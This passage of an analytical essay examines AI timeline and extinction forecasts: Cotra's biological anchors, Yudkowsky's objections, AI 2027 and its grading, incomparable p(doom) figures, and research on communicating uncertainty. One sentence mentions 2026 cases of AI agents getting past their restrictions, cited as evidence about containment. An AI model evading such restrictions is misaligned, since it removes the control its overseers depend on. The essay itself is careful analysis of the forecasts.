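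Delaying credit would counter the immediate reward for sounding precise. A journalist who quotes a forecast could wait until its outcome is known before calling the forecaster an expert. Waiting isn't enough if readers have to look up the forecaster's record themselves, because people who listen to confident advisers are the least likely to check. Printing the record next to each new forecast would help more. But the record still wouldn't show whether the person's extinction forecasts are reliable, and newcomers with good arguments would have to wait years for a hearing.

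Readers can check published reasoning without waiting for the outcome. Marcus could show his study, and someone might find the data error before 2035. Nadia would have to admit that she had relied on two articles. Oscar would have to invent his reasoning, and he might do it well, since detail can impress readers just as precision does. A long scenario such as *AI 2027*, which describes the arrival of superintelligence step by step, gives critics many assumptions to attack, but some readers may take the detail as a sign of knowledge. Readers can test the reasoning by asking the forecaster to drop one assumption and say how the probability changes. If Oscar's 70% stays the same whichever assumption he drops, it didn't come from the reasoning.

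## Dated forecasts and the answer "I don't know"

Ajeya Cotra's 169-page forecast from 2020 estimated when *transformative AI* would arrive and let readers change its assumptions to see how the date moved. Cotra worked at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds much of the research on AI risk. She defined transformative AI as AI that makes the world economy grow about ten times as fast, roughly the acceleration that came with the Industrial Revolution. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* gives her estimate as a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

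Cotra's method compares the computation needed to train transformative AI with the computation developers can afford, both measured in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). The first falls as researchers find more efficient methods, and the second rises as chips get cheaper and budgets grow. Transformative AI becomes possible when the two meet. GPT-3, the most advanced model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP to train, but nobody knew how much transformative AI would take. Cotra made six guesses, mostly drawn from biology, and weighted them by plausibility.

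| Anchor | Assumption | Median FLOP with 2020 methods |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Training takes what a brain uses while growing up, plus an allowance for inefficiency | 10²⁸ |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized network learns from very short tasks | 10³¹ |
| Genome | The network has about as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ |
| Medium horizon | A brain-sized network learns from longer tasks | 3 × 10³⁴ |
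| Long horizon | A brain-sized network learns from very long tasks | 10³⁸ |
| Evolution | Training takes what all animal brains have used since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ |

The largest guess in Cotra's forecast is ten trillion times the smallest. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 review of the forecast, this range mattered surprisingly little because the extremes roughly cancel out. The growth rates mattered much more. Cotra expected effective computation (the amount available, adjusted for better methods) to grow about 3.6 times a year. In a 2025 review, John Crox used Epoch AI's data to put the real figure at 10.7.

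If effective computation has to grow by a factor of 10¹² from its 2020 level, it would do so by 2042 at Cotra's rate and by 2032 at the actual rate. Her median was later than 2042, partly because she expected spending to slow down. Most of the difference between the two dates comes from her assumption that methods would improve by about 30% a year, when they improved by about 200%. Correcting only that assumption raises growth to a factor of 8.3 a year and brings the date to 2033.

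Cotra had warned readers that she had spent less time on this input than on any other main part of the model. Her main source was a paper on image recognition, in which the computation needed for a fixed result had halved every 16 months. She lengthened this to 2 to 3.5 years, reasoning that progress is easier on a narrow task with a clear benchmark. If she had kept the 16 months, the same rough calculation would have given 2038.

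Crox's figures show that Cotra's inputs were wrong, but they can't settle whether her date was, because transformative AI hasn't arrived. When Crox put the new figures into a 2023 successor to her model, it gave 2030. Scott Alexander writes on Astral Codex Ten that this matches current opinion, but he co-wrote *AI 2027*, so he isn't a neutral judge of early dates.

Cotra revised her forecast in 2022, long before Crox's review. Her median moved ten years earlier, to about 2040, with a 15% chance by 2030 and 35% by 2036. The most important reason was a change in what she was predicting. She had imagined AI that could do almost everything a remote worker does, but now thought that automating AI research would be enough, since the resulting systems could soon do the rest.

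Cotra's readers found a further problem within days. She had also given a 10% chance by 2026, which left only 5% for the four years to 2030 and then 20% for the six years after that. Nobody could see why the danger should dip in the late 2020s, and Cotra apparently agreed that the 2026 figure looked a bit high. Readers could not have found this problem if she had said only "probably within a few decades".

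### Yudkowsky's objections

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), Yudkowsky argued that Cotra's whole approach repeated an earlier mistake. In 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted human-level AI for about 2010, when he expected supercomputers to match the brain at 10 trillion operations a second. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, but human-level AI didn't follow. Yudkowsky argued that the date also depends on how fast knowledge grows and how much computation a given level of knowledge requires, and that Moravec knew neither.

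Yudkowsky pointed out that a brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody would forecast AI by asking when computers will have 20 watts, because brains and chips obviously use energy differently. He thought they use computation just as differently, and that comparing their computation looks reasonable only because nobody understands how a brain computes.

Cotra's model allowed for growing knowledge through the rate at which methods improve. Yudkowsky expected new methods to be too different for any steady rate to capture, and on this he has done worse than she has. Astral Codex Ten finds no such break as of 2026, though someone could argue that the reasoning models of 2024, which spend extra computation on each answer, were one. He did better in arguing that 2050 was too late an estimate for AI. Even if existing methods would take that long, he argued, researchers would find faster ones first.

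Yudkowsky's objection to the report's presentation bears most directly on false precision. Cotra gave wide ranges and several alternative calculations, and Yudkowsky thought these would make readers trust the result more when they should have thrown the model away. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, complained more mildly that Cotra had entered fixed values for inputs such as the rate of improvement instead of ranges, which made the result look more certain than it was. The model gave less than a 10% probability to dates as early as many people now expect.

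Kokotajlo's experience supports both sides. He recalls changing each input in Cotra's spreadsheet to what he thought was more accurate and getting a median of around 2030. Yudkowsky asked why people using a method that can give either 2030 or 2050 don't admit that they start with an intuition and choose the inputs afterward. Kokotajlo answered that working with the model had changed his intuitions. Even if Yudkowsky is right that the intuition comes first, the spreadsheet showed which inputs Kokotajlo and Cotra disagreed about, and Crox could later compare some of those with data. Motives can't be compared with data in this way. A reader commenting on Astral Codex Ten suspected that social pressure had made Cotra's date too late, but admitted that this was hard to falsify.

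### What "I don't know" commits a person to

Yudkowsky returned to the subject in a forum debate in December 2025, saying that Cotra would have done better to answer "I don't know" than to say a lot of wrong things. He believed that Open Philanthropy had let estimates like hers control its funding. People who knew the foundation disputed this, and one person replied that most of its AI safety money had probably gone to work aimed at earlier dates or higher risks.

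Whether "I don't know" beats a wrong estimate depends on what the speaker means by it, which people seldom specify. Suppose it means that transformative AI is equally likely to arrive in any of the next 100 years, or 1% a year. Cotra's forecast works out at about 0.9% a year up to 2031 and 1.9% a year from then until 2052. If transformative AI arrives in 2033, she will have given that year almost twice the probability that the person who said "I don't know" did, even though her median was nearly twenty years too late. But if "I don't know" means an equal chance in each of the next 30 years, or 3.3% a year, that person will have given 2033 a higher probability than Cotra did.

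"I don't know" can also mean that the speaker has no probabilities to offer. That is a fair position, but Yudkowsky had gone further by telling Cotra that her dates were too late. When a participant in the debate asked why he had added that, Yudkowsky replied that if someone offers a humble best guess and he calls it invalid, there is "a certain justice" in their asking which way it errs. The question is fair because anyone who thinks 2050 is as likely to be too early as too late has accepted 2050 as their median. A critic who rejects that date therefore has to say whether it is too early or too late, or decline to have a median.

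Some people take "I don't know" as a reason to expect a later date. In Yudkowsky's 2021 dialogue, an imaginary critic argues that admitting one might be wrong should widen one's forecast and so push the median later. Yudkowsky answers that a forecast centred 50,000 years from now is even wider, and nobody would call it modest. General doubt doesn't favour a late date over an early one. Astral Codex Ten complains that many of Cotra's critics moved from "the model is uncertain" to "there is no need to worry", which is the same error.

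Another participant in the December debate thought Yudkowsky had been making forecasts all along. The participant cited his 2017 bet with Caplan and a December 2022 post saying that parents conceiving then "may have a fair chance" of their child living to see kindergarten, which would be in 2028. The participant also noted that Yudkowsky had attacked late dates much more often than early ones, and had called people who believed in a 2050 date fools. From this evidence, the participant inferred that Yudkowsky's median was between 2028 and 2030, and argued that his implied forecast will look worse than Cotra's explicit one if AI able to destroy humanity comes after 2037.

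Some of this evidence is weak. The bet was a loan that could have suited someone with much later dates. The 2022 post was meant to temper excitement about ChatGPT, and "a fair chance" need not mean 50%. Yudkowsky says he has long told people of all views to stop trading timelines "as if they were astrological signs". The best evidence is his own statement in 2021 that his behaviour seemed to reveal a median "well before 2050". That shows he disagreed with Cotra, but it is too vague to score him on. An arrival in 2038 would count as a failure on the participant's reading and a success on his own words, whereas Cotra's forecast doesn't leave that room for interpretation.

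Recorded dates can also correct memories of what a group believed. Yudkowsky had included Oxford researchers in his complaint about late timelines. In reply, someone who had run a private exercise at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute in 2017 listed the medians that eight people had drawn. They ranged from 2024 to 2079, and their median was 2034.

### The year in the title

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a future in which AI takes over the work of programmers and then of AI researchers, and reaches superintelligence by the end of 2027. When the authors published it, 2027 was their single most likely year and their medians were somewhat later, but many readers took the scenario as a prediction for 2027. In November 2025 the authors added a note saying they didn't know when general AI would arrive.

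A forecast's most likely year can differ from its median. Suppose someone gives AGI a 6% chance of arriving in 2026, 18% in 2027, 14% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and 8% in 2030, with the rest spread over later years or never. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2030, when the running total first passes 50%. The same person thinks it 82% likely that AGI will not arrive in 2027.

A scenario is even less likely to come true than a dated forecast, because it adds details to the date. If a story has ten steps, each with an 80% chance given the ones before, the chance that all ten happen is only 11%. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, said that vague claims are more likely to be true, but that he thinks working out a specific story is valuable even if that story is improbable. He also said that the scenario's dates were close to lead author Kokotajlo's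 median forecast when the writing began. By publication, they were somewhat earlier than Kokotajlo's median.

In the December debate, Yudkowsky argued that the title sacrificed credibility in 2027 for the sake of "pretending to be a prophet". He thought the authors had gained short-term attention in a way that hurt more cooperative people, presumably those who would share the embarrassment. He had said nothing at the time because he expected no effect. Kokotajlo answered that the authors had interviewed Yudkowsky early on and would probably have changed the title if he had objected. Kokotajlo later clarified that they hadn't yet chosen the title when they interviewed him. Yudkowsky said his silence may have been an error.

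Kokotajlo originally preferred the title "What 2027 Looks Like". In hindsight, he thought only one of his top three choices, "What Superintelligence Looks Like", would have been better than the published title. Someone objected to that choice because the text has about seven paragraphs on what superintelligence looks like and is mostly about when powerful AI arrives. Another participant defended the published title by saying the alternatives would have attracted less attention, partly conceding Yudkowsky's point.

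Oliver Habryka argued that people who believe in such short timelines should say so loudly, so that others can take the problem seriously and they themselves can "stand corrected" if nothing happens. That is a good reason to publish the belief but a weaker reason to choose the title, because the authors' forecast covered a range of years and the title gave only the most likely one. If 2027 passes without AGI, the forecaster in the invented example will have made only a small error. The likelihood ratio against her, compared with someone who gave 2027 a 2% chance, is 0.98/0.82, or about 1.2. But people who remember the title will think she was simply wrong.

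A participant called Boaz doubted that the year in the title would matter much. Boaz argued that if AI has plainly stopped looking like a normal technology by the end of 2027, nobody will object to the title, and if it hasn't, the title "AI 2029" wouldn't have helped. This seems right about how the public will judge the forecast, but it also means that their judgment will depend on the general impression AI makes at the time, and very little on what the forecast said.

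### The model behind the date

In June 2025 a physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of the model behind the dates. Part of the model extrapolated METR's measurements of *time horizon*, the length of the tasks, measured in human working time, that an AI can complete with a given reliability. One version assumed that each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes five months, infinitely many doublings take a total of 5/(1 − 0.9) = 50 months, so the horizon becomes infinite at that point.

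Such a curve makes the forecast depend less on the data. Suppose AI needs ten more doublings to replace programmers. They take 50 months at a steady five months each, but 33 with the shrinking intervals. Now suppose today's AI is about a thousand times less capable than first assumed, so it needs twenty doublings. The forecast date is then 50 months later with steady intervals, but only 11 months later with shrinking ones. titotal argued that the assumption of shrinking intervals had too little evidence behind it to affect the forecast this much.

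Lifland accepted some of the criticisms, corrected the model and defended the idea that progress could speed up in this way. His median for AGI went from 2031 in April 2025 to 2033 in July, partly because of the corrections. The model gave December 2028 for a superhuman programmer, but he had said 2030 because he thought it might be missing something. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) listed disagreement over the shape of the curve among the method's "huge weaknesses".

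They now prefer to forecast from *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies. Their milestone is the *automated coder*, an AI that a company would keep even if that meant firing all its human programmers. Kokotajlo estimates that the current uplift is 2. In the simplest version of the method, using his figures, the part of the uplift above 1 doubles every five months until AI makes programmers 20 times as fast. The other estimates in the table appear in the same update, and the dates are counted from August 2026.

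| Current uplift | Basis | Automated coder |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | Low end of a METR study | Spring 2030 |
| 1.2 | High end of the same study | Spring 2029 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's estimate | Spring 2028 |
| 4 | Survey of Anthropic staff | Autumn 2027 |

METR thinks its figures are too low, because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff may overrate their own product. The four dates span two and a half years, and they differ only because people disagree about how useful AI is to programmers now.

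Lifland and colleagues also forecast from time horizons and from AI companies' revenue, and all three methods gave similar dates. Kokotajlo took this as a reason to be somewhat more confident. According to a footnote in the AI Futures Project update, the authors may have chosen inputs that favoured their existing views, and Lifland saw results from the simple version before he set his inputs for uplift. The agreement between the methods is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between three independent measurements would be. Yudkowsky's complaint about Cotra's alternative calculations applies here too.

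### Grading the scenario

The details that made *AI 2027* unlikely as a whole also let its authors measure how far off it was. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared its numbers for 2025 with what happened and expressed the result as a pace, where 100% means that events are matching the scenario's schedule. In February 2026 they put the overall pace at about 65% and found most of the non-numerical predictions on schedule. In July they added that newer data suggested "more like 75%". At that pace, something the scenario placed two years after its start would take two years and eight months.

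The result depended on how the predictions were averaged. Grouping them by category gave between 58% and 66%, while counting each prediction separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo used the lower figures for their headline, which is to their credit. By August their estimate was 70–90%, but they had since dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions and the late-2025 computing predictions from the comparison. So the rise from 65% doesn't by itself show that AI had caught up with the story.

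They also reported failures that can't be expressed as a pace. The scenario had China merging its AI projects into one national effort by mid-2026, and they judged that this hadn't happened. It also had the leading American company secure against criminal gangs and disloyal employees, a standard they thought neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had met. Their largest numerical error was in a survey measure of how much attention the public pays to AI. They wondered whether they had picked the wrong measure, since AI did seem more prominent than a year before. They may be right, but choosing a measure in advance is supposed to prevent that kind of excuse.

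At a pace of 75%, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60%, in early 2028. Kokotajlo used this as a further check on his forecast. His median for the automated coder had already moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the first quarter of 2026, and Lifland's had moved by a similar amount, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Lifland had pushed his dates back in 2025 and brought them forward in 2026, as one would expect of someone who follows the evidence.

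The August update showed that the forecasters had never settled whether they were predicting what would happen or what would happen if nobody slowed AI down. Their supporting documents implied the first, but some forecasters had been assuming the second. The group had been publishing medians to the nearest few months while its members answered different questions. They have now agreed to forecast only what happens if development goes as fast as is technically feasible. This question is clearer, but if governments or companies slow AI down, nobody will be able to check whether the dates were right.

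By the autumn the AI Futures Project had apparently moved its forecasts earlier again. *Quickly, There's No Time*, a response to a further update, disagrees with the project and puts the chance that AI fully automates AI research in 2027 below 50%. Its author still thinks the chance is substantial, and worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, also from the autumn of 2026, argues that the *AI 2027* story is drifting further from reality. In OpenAI's records of the work its staff give to AI, the length of task that AI completed 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than *AI 2027* projects. The essay attributes the difference to benchmarks favouring tidy tasks that a computer can mark, while real work is messy.

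An outsider could make that criticism only because *AI 2027* included a specific curve, just as Crox could find Cotra's largest error because she had written down a rate. The year in the title contributed little, since the scenario could have had the same curve under another name. But the authors never said which measure would decide whether the scenario was on track. They can cite an average of many measures and their critic can cite OpenAI's records, with no rule agreed beforehand for choosing between them.

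## What a stated probability of doom tells the public

In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives" in a post that drew over 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, backed him and put the chance of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) listed older estimates alongside this one. Geoffrey Hinton has estimated a 10% to 20% chance that AI causes human extinction, Elon Musk has given estimates as high as 20%, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly".

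These estimates are hard to compare, though they look like similar estimates of one danger. Hubinger's covers ten years, Hinton's has no date, and things could go really, really badly without humanity dying out. If Hinton was thinking of the whole century, Hubinger could be several times as worried about the next decade as Hinton is, and readers couldn't tell that from the numbers.

### Identical beliefs, different numbers

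Priya and Tom are two invented people who agree completely about AI risk. Both think there is a 50% chance that someone builds superintelligence by 2050, and a 50% chance that governments impose strict new safety rules first. If someone builds it without the rules, they expect a 15% chance of extinction and a further 25% chance of permanent disempowerment, in which people survive but never regain control of their future. With the rules, they give each outcome a 5% chance. For simplicity, assume that any catastrophe follows at once, that it can't happen without superintelligence, and that the rules don't affect whether anyone builds it.

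| Question | Their shared answer |
|---|---|
| Will AI cause extinction by 2050? | 5% |
| Will AI cause extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2050? | 12.5% |
| The same, if someone builds superintelligence by 2050 | 25% |
| The same, if someone builds it by 2050 without new rules | 40% |

The first answer is 0.5 × (0.5 × 15% + 0.5 × 5%) = 5%. Asked for a p(doom), Priya gives the first figure and Tom gives the last, and a newspaper that printed both would report an eightfold disagreement between two people who have none. Changing the date would produce still more figures. If they were 90% sure of superintelligence by 2100 and nothing else changed, their chance of extinction by then would be 9%. (The eightfold gap between experts and superforecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament was a real disagreement, because everyone there answered the same question.)

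Survey results also depend on who is asked and what they are told to assume. In 2023, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Their median answer was 5% and their mean was 16.2%, so one group's answers to one question can yield two headline figures. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, asked the audience at a Harvard book talk in March 2026 nearly the same question, but told them to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. Before the talk, the median answer fell between 40% and 60%. Kestin and Soares accept that the added assumption may have raised the estimates, but it can't be the whole explanation, since these people had chosen to attend a talk on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

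An earlier survey also found a median answer of 5%, but to a different question. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) describes that figure as the chance that AI with human-level intelligence leads to outcomes such as extinction. That probability is conditional on AI reaching human-level intelligence, and the 2023 question had no such condition.

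People who have thought little about the subject may have no stable number to report. *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, by titotal, quotes a Forecasting Research Institute survey of 912 college graduates, whose median estimate of the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 was 2% when they answered as a percentage. In a follow-up, the researchers first gave examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then asked people to fill in the X in "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 30 million, 600,000 times smaller.

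titotal attributes the drop to anchoring, the tendency of a guess to stay near whatever number a person has just met. Percentages may also pull answers up, because people rarely use them for anything below 1%. The follow-up changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so it can't show which mattered more. Specialists might be steadier, but a public figure of "2%" from such a survey reflects the answer box at least as much as the danger.

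### Narayanan and Kapoor's case against using the numbers

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that a government that forbids companies to release AI models openly owes its citizens an explanation, because the law burdens people who may reject the government's beliefs. Someone who offers odds on a horse race needn't explain them, because nobody has to take the bet. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that a probability used to justify such a law must come from a method that a sceptic could examine. They know of three ways to estimate such a probability, and think that none works for human extinction caused by AI.

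The first way to justify a probability is induction from past cases. An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, called a *reference class*, and the estimate might vary by 20% depending on which drivers count as similar. For AI extinction, people have proposed animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these indicates whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it. They admit that uniqueness is a matter of degree. No country had left the euro when forecasters considered a Greek exit in 2015, but Philip Tetlock pointed out that they could compare it to failed negotiations or treaty withdrawals.

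A forecaster can also deduce a probability from a theory. Narayanan and Kapoor think this works for only one existential risk, asteroid impacts. Thousands of small impacts show how frequency falls with size, and data from nuclear tests help physicists calculate how big an impact would darken the skies and ruin agriculture worldwide. There is no comparable theory for AI. Estimates based on how much computation the brain does, like Cotra's, rest on less well-supported assumptions and don't address loss of control.

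*AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026) classifies existential risk by the ways humanity might survive AI. Suppose there are four independent ways to survive, and doom requires all of them to fail. If each has a 50% chance of failing, the probability of doom is 6%. At 80% each it is 41%, and at 90% it is 66%. Splitting up the question helps two people find where they disagree, but they still have to estimate the four inputs by judgement.

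Multiplying the chances of separate stages assumes that they are independent, which is also a guess. In 2015 Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, about what you get by multiplying six stages with a 50% chance each. Trump won, and titotal thinks the most likely mistake was ignoring the correlation between stages, since a candidate who survives one is more likely to survive the next. Safeguards against AI could similarly fail together, and multiplying their separate chances of failure would then make doom look too unlikely.

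That leaves only judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) quotes Hinton, who makes such estimates himself, as telling CNN that anybody who does so is "really just making a wild guess". A good track record might justify trusting a guess without an explanation, but nobody has one for predicting extinction, and Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that any record could expose someone who exaggerates rare risks.

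### Which way the guesses lean

Narayanan and Kapoor also think the guesses are probably too high. People become AI researchers partly because they believe AI can change the world, and that belief makes it easy to imagine AI changing it for the worse. Among people who work on AI safety, a high p(doom) seems to have become a sign of commitment to the cause. Forecasting attracts many members of effective altruism, a movement that worries a lot about existential risk.

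People who know little about an event may overestimate its probability because they are reluctant to be too certain that it won't happen. titotal imagines a man called Ed who is asked how likely the Yellowstone supervolcano is to have a giant eruption in the next 50 years. Ed knows nothing about volcanoes, thinks it would be arrogant to be 99% sure of anything, and says 5%. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, so his answer is about 700 times too high.

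But other pressures push estimates of the risk down. titotal lists the habit of expecting the future to resemble the present and the wish to avoid distressing information. Kestin and Soares suggest that people who have chosen a career in AI may be inclined to underrate its dangers. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in a footnote that forecasters might also underestimate the risk, but they set this aside because, they argue, the people who cite high estimates want to restrict others' freedom and so carry the burden of proof.

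That may be a sound rule about who has to justify a law, but it isn't evidence that the estimates are too high. An estimate will always seem inflated to someone who considers only the pressures that raise it. The burden of proof also depends on who is seen as imposing on whom. A company that wants to store explosives next to a town normally has to show that this is safe, and the townspeople don't first have to prove that the explosives will go off. Someone who thinks AI development resembles this case will put the burden on the developers.

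### What the defenders of numbers reply

A Metaculus staff member argued in a reply that everyone makes claims about the future, and that people who avoid numbers make vaguer ones. The reply gives the example of two people who disagree about AI. The first puts the chance of extinction at one in a million, but would raise it to one in a thousand if hackers used AI to shut down the US power grid for a day, which she thinks has a 1% chance of happening. The second puts the chance of extinction at 10%, gives the attack an 80% chance, and would move only to 10.2% if it happened. Their numbers show that the attack would shock the first person but hardly surprise the second.

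The first person's three figures in the example are inconsistent. A 1% chance of later raising her estimate to one in a thousand means that her estimate now should be at least 1 in 100,000, which is ten times the one she gave. She has to change at least one of the figures. This strengthens the case for numbers, because nobody could have caught the inconsistency if she had said that extinction was "extremely unlikely" but would worry her more after an attack.

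The same reply cites Metaculus' forecasts that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. The probability was 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% on 28 January and 70% on 11 February, thirteen days before the invasion. Newspapers were still publishing confident articles on both sides. Readers could see from the figures that forecasters thought an invasion increasingly likely, which they could not learn from President Biden's phrase in January, "distinct possibility". But those forecasters could watch troop movements, and they were predicting a clearly defined event that was weeks away. Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of that kind, so the example doesn't answer their objection to forecasts of extinction.

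Scott Alexander has defended giving probabilities to unique events. Narayanan and Kapoor say they largely agree with him, because they object to the quality of the estimates of AI extinction risk and not to the idea of making them. In titotal's retelling, Alexander had earlier argued that even a made-up number can carry information, since someone who has never looked up the population of Tanzania still knows that it is more than ten and less than a trillion. titotal replies that general knowledge about countries narrows a guess about Tanzania to about five orders of magnitude, but no such knowledge limits how small the probability of extinction might be. Both points seem right, and a government can reasonably decline to rely on a probability of extinction that a person reasonably holds.

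The most damaging reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that their own policy advice includes a forecast about existential risk. They oppose restrictions on AI development, which they call unnecessary and likely to increase that risk. A reader commenting under their essay asked how they could know this if nobody can estimate the risk. By their own standard, the claim needs a method behind it, because it is a forecast about an unprecedented event. The 2024 essay gives no argument for it, though they promised one in a later essay.

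They also say that governments should choose policies that suit a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. The same reader wanted policies that also do good if the risk is high. Uncertainty is then no longer a reason to leave AI development alone, because a lack of restrictions might be disastrous if the risk is high, just as restrictions might be wasteful if it is negligible.

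Another reader pointed out that a legislator needs to know how much a policy would change the risk, and p(doom) doesn't include that information. Scientists can estimate how dangerous an asteroid would be if nobody did anything. AI has no such baseline, because people have to build it for the danger to exist and developers already try to make their products controllable. In the example above, the new rules would lower the chance of a superintelligence catastrophe from 40% to 10%. Neither Priya nor Tom mentioned that 30-point reduction, which is what a legislator would most want to hear from them.

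In 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that forecasts of extinction could become reliable one day, but they did not expect this soon. The break-ins of 2026 have since given researchers real cases of AI agents getting past their restrictions. These cases are evidence about whether containment works, but they don't show how often such failures lead to extinction, so the complaint about the missing reference class still holds.

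### Lina Khan's 15% and a statement without a number

While she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, Lina Khan said that her p(doom) was about 15% and that this made her a techno-optimist. Narayanan and Kapoor, who say this bewildered experts, would set the threshold for techno-optimism about a thousand times lower, at roughly 0.015%. In September 2026, Hubinger's figure of just over 10% caused panic. Axios compared it to hearing Boeing's head of safety say, just before takeoff, that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe.

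Khan may have been comparing herself with people who say 50%, or thinking of the 85% chance that things go well. Both are valid ways to understand the number. A probability doesn't include a point of comparison or a recommended response, so her listeners learned little about which policies she would support. Narayanan and Kapoor call the general pattern a pointless translation, in which experts turn vague fears into precise-looking numbers and policymakers turn the numbers back into vague fears.

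The Center for AI Safety's Statement on AI Risk, published in May 2023, gives no probability of extinction. Its single sentence says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and compares that risk with pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and executives signed it, including Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Narayanan and Kapoor strongly disagree with the statement but call it "admirably blunt".

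Someone who gives extinction a 1% chance and someone who gives it 50% could both sign the statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, because they agree on that much. Their published estimates would not show this agreement. But "priority" is as vague as "doom", and three company heads signed and went on building more powerful systems. Kestin and Soares report that 70% of 1,001 US voters endorsed the statement in a July 2023 poll, compared with about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates in 2024. Neither poll shows what the people who agreed would give up to reduce the risk.

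*A simple argument that AI poses nontrivial danger* makes a case for concern without giving a probability, and calls talk of a precise p(doom) "distracting at best". It argues that AI will probably change life very fast, that fast change is hard to steer when powerful groups want different things, and that the result could therefore be very bad for people. It concludes only that a bad result is possible, which would be true even if the chance were one in a billion. Readers still need a rough idea of the size of the risk to decide how much to spend on it. In keeping with its modest conclusion, the essay recommends peace, the rule of law and institutions that respond well to surprises, all of which Narayanan and Kapoor could support.

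The 2026 International AI Safety Report states, according to Axios, that today's systems aren't capable of causing humanity to lose control. Researchers can test what current systems do, so other experts can dispute this claim with evidence. But the claim doesn't contradict Hubinger's figure, which was for the next ten years.

### What admitting uncertainty does to trust

Hinton was honest to call his figure a wild guess, but forecasters may fear that such honesty will lose them their audience. Psychologists have tested whether admitting uncertainty lowers trust, mostly with official statistics. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments. In the first, 1,122 people read a short text that gave an estimate of UK unemployment, of the number of tigers in India or of global warming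 since 1880. One group saw the estimate alone. A second also saw a range, such as 1,413,000 to 1,555,000 for an estimate of 1,484,000 unemployed. A third read that there was some uncertainty and the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

Over four such experiments, with 4,249 people in total, the effects on trust compared with the bare estimate were as follows, in standard deviations.

| Form of the uncertainty | Trust in the number | Trust in its source |
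|---|---|---|
| A numerical range | −0.15 | −0.03 (not significant) |
| A sentence without a range | −0.55 | −0.21 |

The fifth experiment took place on the BBC News website, where 1,531 readers judged an article about unemployment. Some saw the rate as "3.9%", and others as "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)". The second group rated the figure 0.19 standard deviations less certain, but trusted the figure and the statisticians as much as the first group did.

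People seem to react more to how uncertainty is expressed than to how large it is. When van der Bles and colleagues doubled or halved the range around a number, readers thought the number about equally uncertain. If this holds for p(doom), the public might think a forecaster who says "10%, give or take a few points" is about as sure as one who says "anywhere from 1% to 50%".

Those texts described the past and present, but extinction is in the future. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (2023), Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues also tested a forecast. In May 2020 they showed 2,309 people in the UK either the previous week's average number of daily deaths from Covid-19 or a forecast for the next week. The forecast was 591 deaths a day, and some people also saw its range, from 371 to 1,081. Adding a range to either figure had no significant effect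 on trust. Saying only that the number was uncertain lowered trust in it by 0.25 standard deviations, but didn't affect trust in the people who produced it.

The larger study, with 10,519 people in 12 countries, used a present-day estimate and had enough participants to detect small effects. On a seven-point scale, giving a range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points, and saying in words that the number was uncertain lowered it by 0.26. Only the verbal statement lowered trust in the source, by 0.12 points.

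Averages like these can hide opposite reactions. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* reviews studies of how people judged ranges from government agencies. Between 25% and 49% took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, while between 8% and 20% took it as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence.

These results are reassuring for a forecaster who worries about looking weak, but none of the experiments concerned AI. Their ranges also came from counts and statistical models, while a range around someone's p(doom) would be a guess about how uncertain another guess is. Trust is also the wrong goal if the number deserves little of it. Van der Bles and colleagues point out that people can reasonably rely less on a figure after learning that it is uncertain. Hinton calls figures like his 10% to 20% wild guesses, so listeners who discount his estimate for that reason are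 interpreting him correctly.

### Warnings about AI, and warnings that fail

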